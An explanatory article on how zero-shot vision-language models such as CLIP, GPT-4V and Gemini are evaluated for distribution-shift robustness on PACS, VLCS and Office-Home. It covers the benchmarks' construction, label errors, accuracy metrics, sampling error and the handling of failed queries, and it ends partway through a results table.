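# Zero-shot robustness of vision-language models to distribution shift on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home

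## Distribution shift and what a zero-shot test can show about it

PACS, VLCS and Office-Home are three collections of labelled images that researchers use to test whether an image classifier keeps working when the pictures change in style or source. Each collection has four domains, which are groups of images that share a style or source, such as the sketches in PACS. All three date from the 2010s, when classifiers usually learned their classes from the collections' own labelled images. Researchers have since also used them for zero-shot tests of vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. In a zero-shot test, the model is not trained on the benchmark's labelled images and its prompt contains no worked examples. Whether a high score in such a test proves robustness to distribution shift depends on what "shift" refers to when the model has not been trained on any of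 the domains.

### One distribution or two

Supervised learning starts from pairs of an image $x$ and a label $y$. The standard theory treats these pairs as independent draws from a single joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ and assumes that the test pairs come from the same one. If that holds, accuracy on a held-out sample predicts accuracy in use, apart from sampling error. Distribution shift is the case where it fails:

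$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y).$$

A phone app that names garden birds might be trained on pictures that birdwatchers took in daylight with long lenses. A user then photographs a robin through a kitchen window at dusk, and the bird fills only a twentieth of the frame. The distribution of images, $P(X)$, has changed, but the rule that links image to label, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same because the correct label is still "robin". Users may also photograph more pigeons than birdwatchers do, which changes the label frequencies as well.

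The shift in PACS, VLCS and Office-Home is mostly a change in the appearance of the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observe that the domain in such datasets changes the distribution of images but probably carries no information about the true label. They also point out that we cannot test the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution, and that every method for handling a shift replaces it with another untestable assumption.

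### Domain generalisation and the DomainBed protocol

Domain generalisation means training a classifier on some domains and testing it on another. Each training domain $d$ supplies examples from its own distribution $P(X^d,Y^d)$, and the classifier has to do well on a test domain from which it has seen no images, even unlabelled ones. If it may see unlabelled images from the test domain, the task is domain adaptation, which is easier. Domain generalisation is possible only if something stays constant across domains, and methods are based on different assumptions about what that is.

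Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a software testbed, because published methods had used different networks, datasets and tuning rules and nobody could compare them. For a benchmark with four domains the protocol trains on three, tests on the fourth, repeats this until each domain has had its turn, and averages. *CrossFlowDG* (2026), a recent method paper, has the same rule as a formula:

$$\text{LODO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{\setminus i},$$

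where $R_{\setminus i}$ is the accuracy on domain $i$ of a classifier trained on all the others. In PACS, one network learns from photographs, paintings and cartoons and meets sketches only at the test. Three more networks cover the other cases.

The 2020 study tried 20 settings of the training parameters for each algorithm and hidden domain, repeated everything three times with fresh random choices, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Its main result was that plain training on the pooled domains, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), did about as well as eight specialised algorithms. None of them beat ERM's average by more than one point.

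"Leave-one-domain-out" usually means the outer rotation just described, but DomainBed's "leave-one-domain-out cross-validation" is a way of choosing hyperparameters by holding out each of the *training* domains in turn, without using the test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used images from the test domain to make this choice, which they do not regard as valid benchmarking, scores rose by about two points.

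Researchers still use the protocol, including on models that others test zero-shot. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports results for a model that answers in text, which was fine-tuned on the training domains and tested on the withheld one. So a PACS result for a vision-language model may not be zero-shot.

### What zero-shot testing takes away

In computer vision, "zero-shot" used to mean recognising categories absent from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the model CLIP, widened the term to mean generalising to unseen datasets. It added that on many popular image benchmarks, zero-shot tests measure robustness to distribution shift more than the ability to learn a new task. Usage still varies, and *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*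 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for unseen classes in unseen domains without any source-domain images. Its method also adjusts part of the prompt to each test image, which a plain zero-shot test does not do.

Zero-shot evaluation does not rotate the held-out domain, because it involves no training on the benchmark. One frozen model is tested on all four domains, so the four accuracies describe that model, whereas DomainBed's four describe four differently trained networks. When a zero-shot average exceeds the best domain-generalisation average, the two averages therefore measure different things.

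More seriously, $P_{\text{train}}$ is now the pretraining data. For CLIP, this was 400 million image-text pairs that Radford and colleagues collected from the internet with 500,000 search queries. OpenAI released the model but not the pairs. Outsiders know even less about the pretraining data for GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model. Without a known $P_{\text{train}}$, "shift" can refer to a difference between test domains, such as that between photographs and sketches in PACS. Anyone can measure the effect of this difference. "Shift" can also refer to a distance between the benchmark and the web data, but that distance is an assumption.

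In *How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023) wanted images close to GPT-4V's pretraining data so that they could distort them on purpose. They couldn't inspect the data, so they picked domains on which the model had scored well, taking high accuracy as a sign of closeness. That is a reasonable guess, but if high accuracy indicates that the images are familiar, the same accuracy can't also count as evidence that the model copes with unfamiliar ones.

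After zero-shot tests on 14 models, *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that the strong results on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home may be due to training data that included these domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues more broadly that web-scale training has probably exposed CLIP to most of the domains in existing benchmarks, whereas domain generalisation assumes that the target domain is new. It proposes making CLIP unlearn some domains before testing it on them. Both arguments require only domain coverage, meaning that the training data includes the same kinds of images as the test, such as the many sketches and clip art images on the web. Training on the test images themselves is a separate problem called contamination.

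The older protocol also relied on data from outside the source domains, because DomainBed's networks for these benchmarks started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) found that training only a final layer on the source domains beat retraining the whole network after pretraining on labelled images, but not after pretraining on unlabelled ones. The paper interprets this as evidence that labelled pretraining can leak information about the test domain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, makes the more general point that anyone who uses a pretrained model is also using its whole pretraining dataset. When that dataset was ImageNet, researchers could at least inspect it.

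There is still an argument for the zero-shot test. Radford and colleagues reason that a model never trained on a benchmark should not be able to exploit accidental patterns that hold only there, such as a background that goes with one class. They concede in a footnote that the model could exploit patterns the benchmark shares with the pretraining data. This exception could be large for pictures gathered from the web.

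A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one. If a model recognises dogs and guitars in photographs but not in sketches, it has a weakness with those sketches, whatever it trained on, though the sketches may also be hard for people or badly labelled. If it recognises them in both, it may have learned something general about shape, or it may have learned to recognise sketches by training on them.

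### Contrastive and generative models

CLIP is the standard example of a contrastive model, which scores how well an image matches each of several texts. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a text. In training, CLIP received batches of 32,768 image-text pairs and learned to make the two lists similar when the image and text belonged together and dissimilar when they did not. To classify a picture, a researcher writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and takes the class whose text fits best, so the model always picks one of the given classes. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of CLIP, with computing power ranging over nearly two orders of magnitude, so the name alone does not identify a specific model.

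Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, read an image and a prompt and write an answer. According to *Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), developers usually connect an image encoder that already matches language, often CLIP's, to a large language model, then train the combination on instructions about images. Zhang and colleagues place LLaVA among these modular designs and GPT-4V and Gemini among systems tuned end to end. A generative model that contains CLIP's encoder inherits what that encoder learned from the web, so good results from both on the same domain are not two independent findings. For a classification test, the researcher lists the classes in the prompt, but the model may write an answer that isn't on the list. GPT-4V and the first Gemini date from 2023, and newer models have since replaced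 both.

### Average, worst domain and gap

Three numbers summarise a set of per-domain accuracies. The average accuracy is their mean, with each domain counting equally however many images it holds. The worst-domain accuracy is the lowest of them. The domain gap is the best minus the worst. Two invented models on a PACS-like benchmark (figures in per cent, gap in percentage points) show why the average alone is not enough:

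| | Photo | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Average | Worst domain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 90 | 89 | 89 | 90 | 89 | 3 |
| Model B | 99 | 96 | 93 | 72 | 90 | 72 | 27 |

Someone sorting holiday photographs should choose B. Someone who does not know what pictures will arrive should choose A.

In published results too, the method with the higher average can have the lower worst-domain accuracy. On VLCS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported an average of 77.4% for ERM, against 75.9% for the best earlier method, and counted it as an improvement. Across domains, ERM's accuracy ranged from 63.3% to 97.6%, a gap of 34.3 points, while the earlier method's ranged from 67.6% to 95.5%, a gap of 27.9 points. ERM's accuracy on its worst domain was therefore over four points lower. The differences are smaller on PACS, where ERM has the higher average (85.7% against 84.5%) but slightly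 lower worst-domain accuracy (78.0% against 78.6%).

The gap should be reported alongside the accuracies because it can mislead on its own. A model that scores 40% on every domain has a gap of zero but is wrong most of the time. When average accuracy is near 100%, the gap has to be small. If the average over four domains is 98%, for example, the errors total only eight percentage points, so the worst domain cannot fall below 92%. The gap also mixes the model's weakness in a style with the difficulty of the pictures themselves.

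### Effective robustness

A better model tends to score higher on both familiar and shifted images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate this effect from robustness itself. In their example, one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

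Their measure is effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what accuracy on the standard test predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is a baseline curve. The curve comes from fitting a straight line to the two accuracies of 78 ordinary ImageNet models on a logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the line predicts 70% on the shifted set and a model scores 75%, its effective robustness is five points. On shifts where the test images came from a different collection process, few of the 204 models tested rose clearly above the line, and the main exceptions had trained on much more data. Even their gains were small, 2.1 points for one of the best, and a model trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness.

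CLIP appeared to be a large improvement by this measure. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven shifted test sets. When they trained a classifier on CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly.

Using ImageNet as the reference can favour CLIP in comparisons with models trained on ImageNet, because CLIP's training distribution is different. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, a public collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the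 reference was a test set drawn from YFCC. Each group had low accuracy on the reference drawn from the other's training distribution, so the line predicted low accuracy under shift, and the group looked robust by exceeding it. When Shi and colleagues predicted shifted accuracy from both references at once, CLIP's apparent advantage diminished.

That repair needs a labelled sample of the pretraining data. Shi and colleagues could make one for YFCC and for LAION, another public collection, by matching captions to class names. Nobody outside the companies that built GPT-4V and Gemini can do this for those models. One could use the photographs in PACS as a stand-in and test whether a model does better on sketches than its accuracy on photographs predicts. But this assumes that photographs are the model's in-distribution data, and in the YFCC comparison the conclusion reversed when the choice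 of in-distribution data changed. The method also works badly when accuracy on photographs is close to 100%. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%. With a baseline line of slope one, one extra point on photographs would therefore raise the expected accuracy on sketches from 80% to 89%.

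## What PACS, VLCS and Office-Home contain

"Domain" means something different in each of the three benchmarks. In PACS, a domain is a medium, such as painting or cartoon. In VLCS, it is an older collection of photographs. Office-Home's domains differ in both medium and setting, and include clip art and product pictures without a background. A drop in accuracy between domains therefore needs a different explanation in each benchmark.

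| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4: photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 | 9,991 | 0.143 |
| VLCS | 4: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101, SUN09 | 5 | 10,729 | 0.20 |
| Office-Home | 4: Art, Clipart, Product, Real-World | 65 | 15,588 | about 0.015 |

The totals come from *Bringing Equity to Classification* (2023). Chance accuracy, the expected score from picking a class at random, is $1/K$ for $K$ classes. It matters when comparing benchmarks because 60% accuracy is three times chance on VLCS and 39 times chance on Office-Home. When some classes have more images than others, always predicting the most common class scores above chance.

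### PACS: a change of medium

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built PACS because they thought existing tests of domain generalisation used the wrong kind of domain. Those tests contained only photographs, which differed in the camera or collection they came from. Li and colleagues argued that photographs are plentiful, so anyone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can collect more of them. Sketches and particular styles of painting are scarce, so a classifier for them has to reuse what it learned from other domains. They also thought the tests had become too easy, since deep networks already handled much of the difference between cameras and collections.

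The scarcity argument was about training a classifier on labelled images in 2017. It is weaker for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of which may be drawings.

Li and colleagues built PACS from seven classes that several image sources had in common: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. The photographs came from Caltech256, Sketchy and Google Images, the sketches from Sketchy and TU-Berlin, and the paintings and cartoons from Google Images. Li and colleagues name no annotators. The images from existing collections presumably kept their original labels, but someone must have decided which Google results to keep, and it is unclear how strictly. The correct label for a sketch can also be ambiguous. If someone tries to draw a giraffe and the result looks like a horse, the label could reflect either what they intended or what the picture looks like.

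*Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS. Sketches make up 39% of the images, so they have the most weight in an accuracy computed over all the images. Averaging the four domain accuracies instead weights the domains equally, so each photograph counts about 2.4 times as much as each sketch.

Li and colleagues compared the shift in PACS with the shift in VLCS in two ways. First they ran the images through a pretrained network, averaged the features within each domain and normalised the averages so that they could treat them as probability distributions. They then calculated

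$$D_{\text{shift}} = \frac{1}{m \times n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lambda_i \, \text{KLD}(D_i^s \,\|\, D_j^t).$$

Here $D_i^s$ is one of the $n$ training domains and $D_j^t$ one of the $m$ test domains. KLD is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\lambda_i$ corrects for unequal domain sizes. The result was clearly larger for PACS than for VLCS. The other comparison measured how much accuracy dropped when a network was trained on the other three domains instead of the one it was tested on. The average drop was 20.2% for PACS and 10.0% for VLCS.

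Both results depend on the networks used at the time. Li and colleagues' baseline was AlexNet, an early deep network, pretrained on ImageNet's photographs and then trained on the pooled source domains. It scored 87.7% when photographs were the unseen domain and 54.1% when sketches were. Some of that difference must come from the pretraining, since the network had already learned from photographs before it was trained on PACS. For a model with other pretraining data, the gaps between the same four domains could be much smaller.

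### VLCS: a change of photo collection

VLCS is named after the initials of four photo collections: PASCAL VOC 2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. Its classes are bird, car, chair, dog and person, which all four collections contain. Researchers often credit the benchmark to Fang, Xu and Rockmore (2013), whose *Unbiased Metric Learning* uses several datasets together with web images to reduce dataset bias. *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) had already used the same collections and classes. Nobody took or gathered these pictures to create a shift. The labels come from each collection's original annotators, and the collections used different methods. Caltech101's makers, for instance, searched Google for pictures of 101 kinds of object and cleaned the results by hand.

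Torralba and Efros (2011) gave the reason for treating collections as domains in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a classifier to tell which of twelve well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Differences in subject matter, such as street scenes in some datasets and single objects in others, don't fully explain this result. When they cut out just the cars from five datasets, a classifier still named the right dataset 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Caltech101 tended to show cars from the side, PASCAL showed them from unusual angles, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

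Torralba and Efros suggested four causes:

- Selection bias arises when the makers of a dataset prefer certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or the results of a keyword search.
- Capture bias arises because photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways.
- Label bias arises when categories are poorly defined, so that one annotator writes "grass" and another "lawn".
- Negative-set bias concerns the images that do *not* show the object. A classifier learns what a car is partly from the "not car" examples, and no dataset can hold a fair sample of everything that isn't a car.

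They then trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on others, measuring average precision, which is 100% if the classifier ranks every image that contains the object above every image that doesn't. A car classifier trained on Caltech101 scored 96.9% on Caltech101, 31.1% on LabelMe, 19.5% on PASCAL and 7.5% on SUN09. Bias doesn't explain that whole drop, because SUN09 was hard even for a classifier trained on it, which scored only 28.2% there. A person classifier trained on PASCAL scored lower on PASCAL (20.7%) than on the other datasets (27.1% on average), some of which were easier.

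These classifiers used hand-designed image features, and deep networks have since narrowed the differences. But VLCS still makes it hard to separate distribution shift from difficulty. A model may score lower on SUN09 than on Caltech101 because it hasn't learned to handle a bias in how SUN09's images were collected, or just because the objects are smaller and more crowded.

Torralba and Efros did not regard the datasets as different domains in any deep sense. They thought all of them were attempts to represent the same visual world, and that the differences were failures of sampling. Khosla and colleagues turned this into a model. For each class, the classifier for collection $i$ has weights

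$$w_i = w_{vw} + \Delta_i,$$

where $w_{vw}$ holds what is true of the object in the visual world at large and $\Delta_i$ holds the bias of the collection. The method learns both parts together, and only $w_{vw}$ goes on to classify images from a collection it has not seen.

As a check, Khosla and colleagues used the bias vectors alone to identify which collection pictures of people came from. The Caltech101 vector achieved an average precision of 0.954, compared with 0.536 for LabelMe, 0.445 for PASCAL and 0.314 for SUN09. A random ranking would give about 0.25. By this measure, VLCS appears to contain one distinctive collection and three that are hard to tell apart. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* (2021) describes the same division between Caltech, whose images centre on an object, and the other three collections, which contain scenes.

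### Office-Home: medium, setting and many classes

*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced Office-Home to provide a domain adaptation benchmark large enough for deep learning. Office, then the most popular object benchmark for domain adaptation, had 4,110 images in 31 classes, and the related Office-Caltech had 2,533 images in 10. Other researchers later used Office-Home to test domain generalisation and zero-shot performance.

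The Art domain contains sketches, paintings and ornamental versions of everyday objects, and Real-World contains ordinary photographs. Venkateswara and colleagues downloaded both from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr. They took the Clipart images from several clip art websites and the Product images, which show objects without a background, from Amazon. They filtered all the images by hand for quality, size and content. This probably removed many wrong pictures, but they report no error rate for the remaining labels.

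Moving from Real-World to Clipart changes the medium, much as in PACS, while moving from Real-World to Product usually changes only the setting. For example, a kettle may be photographed on a crowded worktop in Real-World and against a blank background in Product. Office-Home's Art domain includes both sketches and paintings, which PACS separates, so its scores are not comparable with scores on art paintings in PACS, even though papers often abbreviate both domains to "A" or "Art".

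The domains also differ in difficulty when there is no shift. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from a pretrained network and tested it on held-out images from the same domain. Its accuracy was 66.4% on Product, 59.7% on Real-World, 54.0% on Clipart and 45.0% on Art. A shortage of examples may partly explain the low score on Art. The benchmark averages about 60 images per class in each domain, but one Art class has 15. Image sizes range from 18 by 18 pixels for some clip art to 6,500 by 4,900 for some photographs.

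Many of Office-Home's 65 classes are similar to one another. They include Computer, Laptop, Monitor and TV, as well as Pen, Pencil and Marker, and Desk Lamp is separate from Lamp Shade. PACS has no classes this similar, except perhaps horse and dog when they are badly drawn. A model that handles every medium well can therefore still lose accuracy on Office-Home by assigning a similar but incorrect label to an object it recognised.

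### Pictures with more than one right answer

Khosla and colleagues tested for each class separately whether an image contained it, so a street photograph with a car, its driver and a dog could be a correct example of three classes. Li and colleagues ran one VLCS comparison this way in 2017 but ran another as a five-way test, with one label per image. Zero-shot tests generally use the five-way form. If the street photograph is labelled "car", the prediction "person" counts as wrong even though the driver is in the picture.

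It's hard to say how often a VLCS image shows more than one of the dataset's classes. For comparison, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a complete re-annotation of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 30% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. With 1,000 classes, ImageNet has more ways for a second listed object to appear, but people, cars and chairs often appear together, and three of the four VLCS collections consist of scenes.

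If 30% of the images in one domain showed two of the five classes and the annotator chose between them at random, a model that recognised every object perfectly would match only half of those labels on average, so its expected accuracy could not exceed 85%. In practice, annotators and models probably both favour the largest object, which would make the loss smaller. The loss would still occur mostly in LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL rather than Caltech101, which would widen the accuracy gap between domains.

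In some images, the labelled object is barely noticeable. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, looked at images that a CLIP-style model matched poorly with their labels. They used an automated tool to describe how these differed from well-matched images. Poorly matched car images from SUN09 often showed "historical architecture", presumably as the background to a car. Poorly matched bed images from Office-Home's real-world domain showed children's decorations, which suggests that the photographs took in the whole bedroom. Using an object detector, they confirmed that larger objects tended to match their labels better.

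Office-Home's classes also overlap in meaning. A laptop is a computer, so a picture of a laptop alone has two correct labels. Real-World photographs add the crowding seen in VLCS, because a desk may hold a monitor, a keyboard, a mouse and a mug. Product pictures mostly avoid the crowding but not the overlap. An audit that looked only for wrong labels would miss both problems, because none of these labels is exactly wrong.

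### How many labels are wrong

Teterwak and colleagues also checked for plainly wrong labels, and their check covered all three benchmarks. They used OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. If $u$ is its list of numbers for an image and $v$ its list for the text of the label, the alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

A picture of a dog labelled "house" should get a low score. Teterwak and colleagues divided the scores below 0.2 into intervals of 0.05, drew 100 images at random from each interval for every dataset, and counted the mislabelled ones. They judged the error rate unacceptably high for scores below 0.15 and discarded every image in that range. This removed 12.41% of VLCS, or about 1,330 images. The next highest share was 7.64%, for a different benchmark, DomainNet, so PACS and Office-Home each lost at most that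 share.

The filter removed 12.41% of the images, but the share with wrong labels could be lower or higher. The filter also removed correctly labelled images with small or unusual objects, and Teterwak and colleagues did not count errors among images scoring above 0.2, whose labels matched better. A laptop labelled "Computer" would score well, and so might a horse labelled "dog" if the drawing were vague enough. The samples were also small. With 100 images, an estimated error rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way.

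A fuller audit has people check what the software flags. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how to do this without inspecting every image. The method first estimates how often each given label $\tilde{y}$ goes with each true label $y^*$. The estimated share of errors is whatever remains after adding up the cases where the two agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \sum_{i} \hat{p}(\tilde{y}=i,\, y^*=i).$$

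For a test set of 10,000 images and $\rho = 0.05$, the software would flag the 500 images for which a classifier scores another class above the given label by the widest margin. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then decide whether each flagged image's label is wrong.

The human step is necessary because the model may be wrong when it disagrees with a label. In Guo's ImageNet study, 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. If 61% of the 1,330 discarded VLCS images were also mislabelled, that would be about 810 images, or 7.6% of the benchmark. This is only an illustration, because Teterwak and colleagues used a different filter from Guo's on different images.

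Even when people check every image, the number of label errors they find depends on the rules they use. Guo calculates that 11.1% of ImageNet's original labels are wrong according to one re-annotation and 15.7% according to another, independent one. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the images. Anyone auditing VLCS would face the same difficulty with crowded street scenes, and would have to decide whether "car" is an error when a pedestrian fills most of the picture.

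*Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes Office-Home as "inherently clean" and adds artificial label errors, up to 40% in one experiment, to test a method for noisy labels. That description doesn't necessarily conflict with the low-score check, because a few per cent of wrong labels hardly matter next to 40%, though they matter more once models reach accuracies in the high nineties. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) similarly flips 25% of the labels in PACS at random.

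Random label errors, however, don't represent real ones well. In the Office-Home experiment, a corrupted label was equally likely to become any other class, so a laptop was relabelled as a fork as often as a computer. Human labelling errors mostly confuse things that look alike. In the 2021 audit's example, a tiger in ImageNet is more likely to be mislabelled as a cheetah than as a CD player. These errors are harder to spot, and a model that has learned to confuse the same classes will score higher because of them.

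Teterwak and colleagues also found images with alignment scores above 0.4 because they contained writing related to the label. An image of a clipboard with the word "clipboard" on it, for example, tests a model's ability to read as much as its ability to recognize objects. Such images made up no more than 0.15% of any benchmark. The samples they displayed included one from Office-Home and none from PACS or VLCS.

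### What no score on them can measure

PACS and VLCS share the classes dog and person, and together cover only ten categories, all of which a young child can name. Office-Home adds household and office objects. None of the three datasets tests whether a model recognises unfamiliar categories, such as a rare deep-sea fish or a part from an unusual machine, or whether it can make expert distinctions within a category, such as between dog breeds.

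The three datasets also contain no specialist images. X-rays, satellite views of farmland and microscope images of stained tissue differ from PACS in both how they look and what the model has to name. In PACS the medium changes, but the categories, such as dog, stay the same. A model can therefore be highly accurate across the four PACS domains and still fail on images whose categories it has never learned in any medium.

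Finally, every image belongs to one of the listed classes, so the model never has to recognise that none of the answers fits. Torralba and Efros's work on negative sets suggests how many errors this can hide. They tested object detectors with "not car" and "not person" examples drawn from all six of their datasets instead of only the one used for training. Performance fell by about 20% for SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL, three of the four collections in VLCS. In the five-class version of VLCS, the only classes other than car are bird, chair, dog and person, so a model can score well even if it would label a tractor as a car.

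## How a model's answer becomes an accuracy figure

To calculate accuracy, a tester needs one predicted class for each image to compare with the label. CLIP calculates this class directly. GPT-4V, LLaVA and Gemini write a reply, so the tester has to decide which class the reply names, and what to do when it names none or when no reply arrives. In one set of results from 2023, whether Gemini or GPT-4V ranks first on Office-Home depends on how missing replies are treated.

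### How CLIP picks a class

To choose among $K$ classes, CLIP compares the vector $u$ (its list of numbers for the image) with the vector $v_k$ for each class's text. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, the same measure that Teterwak and colleagues used to look for wrong labels. A function called softmax then converts the cosines into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(u,v_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(u,v_j)/\tau\right)}.$$

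The prediction is the class with the highest $p_k$. CLIP learned the temperature $\tau$ in training, and it is about 0.01 in the models OpenAI released. Dividing the cosines by such a small number magnifies the differences between them, which are often only a few hundredths.

Here is an invented example, a sketch of a dog with three classes to choose from:

| Class text | Cosine | Cosine divided by 0.01 | Probability |
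|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.26 | 26 | 0.880 |
| a photo of a horse | 0.24 | 24 | 0.119 |
| a photo of a giraffe | 0.19 | 19 | 0.001 |

With a temperature of 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.43, 0.35 and 0.21. Dog would still have the highest probability, so the temperature changes CLIP's apparent confidence but not its accuracy.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the cosines. If all three cosines were lower by 0.10, the probabilities would be the same, although none of the texts would fit the picture well. Given a photograph of a tractor, CLIP would still return dog, horse or giraffe, perhaps with a high probability, because it can't abstain or name a class that isn't on the list. Every image therefore produces a valid prediction, and a version of CLIP that had learned nothing would score at about chance.

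The wording of the texts can affect the result. For example, "a photo of a dog" doesn't accurately describe a sketch. A tester could write "a sketch of a dog" for the sketch domain, but this gives the model information about the domain that someone with unsorted pictures wouldn't have. Radford and colleagues reduced the dependence on any single phrase by writing many texts for each class and averaging their vectors.

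### How generative models receive the question

Han and colleagues turned classification into a question about an image. Their prompt for PACS contains the question "What is in this image?" and lists the seven classes as choices. It then provides a three-line template for the chosen answer, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the reasoning behind the answer, and ends with an instruction not to deviate from the template. The model writes its confidence score as text, whereas CLIP's probability is calculated with a formula, but accuracy doesn't take either number into account.

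The template lets a program find the answer line and compare it with the label, but the program still needs rules for what counts as a match. It should probably accept "Dog." and "a dog" for the label "dog", but "dog or wolf" is less clear. A loose rule can also accept wrong answers. If the program only checks whether the label appears in the answer, "Pencil" counts as correct for an Office-Home picture labelled "Pen".

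For one PACS picture of a guitar, GPT-4V answered "person", although its reasoning described "a stylized depiction of a guitar" and expressed high confidence. Han and colleagues took this as a sign that the model needs fine-tuning on specialised data. Another possible explanation is that the template puts the answer before the reasoning. The model generates text in order, so the reasoning can't change the answer.

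Reasoning before answering can help a lot on hard images. In *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLMs for Domain Generalization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested InternVL3-8B, an openly available model, on pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras. The probability it gave to the correct answer rose by about 43 percentage points when it reasoned first. The possible gain on PACS is far smaller, since the models that Han and colleagues tested already got at least 96% of their larger PACS sample right.

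### What a sample of 1,800 images can show

OpenAI allowed each account 100 GPT-4V requests a day, and 500 from 2 December 2023. Han and colleagues therefore tested samples of each benchmark, first with about 180 images and then with about 1,800, drawn at random from every class across the domains. The larger sample is 18% of PACS, 17% of VLCS and 12% of Office-Home. Office-Home has 260 combinations of class and domain, so the larger sample has about seven images per combination on average, and the smaller has less than one. Han and colleagues also tested images that CLIP had got wrong, but those results can't be used to estimate overall accuracy.

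If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the tester draws $n$ images at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

About 95% of samples give an accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true accuracy. If the true accuracy is 89%, that margin is 1.4 percentage points either way with 1,800 images and 4.6 points with 180. If it is 98%, the margin with 1,800 images is about 0.6 points. LLaVA's accuracy on Office-Home was 65.0% in the small sample and 70.3% in the large one, a difference that sampling alone could easily produce.

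Results for single domains are less certain. If the 1,800 images divide evenly, each domain has 450, and the margin at 89% accuracy grows to 2.9 points. Sampling error affects the domain gap more, because the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest of four uncertain accuracies. A model with a true accuracy of 89% in all four domains would show an average gap of about three points from sampling error alone. With 45 images per domain, the average gap would be between nine and ten points.

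When two models are tested on the same images, the comparison is more precise than these margins suggest, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. A proper test would use only the images that exactly one of the models classified correctly, which requires the individual answers as well as the totals.

### Failed queries and the two accuracies

Some queries to GPT-4V and Gemini produced nothing to score. Han and colleagues left these out of the total, so their accuracy is answered-only: correct answers divided by the queries that returned a usable answer. All-query accuracy divides by every query sent and counts a failure as wrong. The two are related by

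$$\text{all-query accuracy} = \text{answered-only accuracy} \times \frac{\text{usable answers}}{\text{queries sent}}.$$

The counts from the larger samples show how much the choice can matter:

| Benchmark | Model | Correct | Usable answers | Answered-only | All-query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | Gemini Pro Vision | 1,528 | 1,658 | 0.922 | 0.849 |
| Office-Home | GPT-4V | 1,599 | 1,800 | 0.888 | 0.888 |
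| PACS | Gemini Pro Vision | 1,770 | 1,782 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
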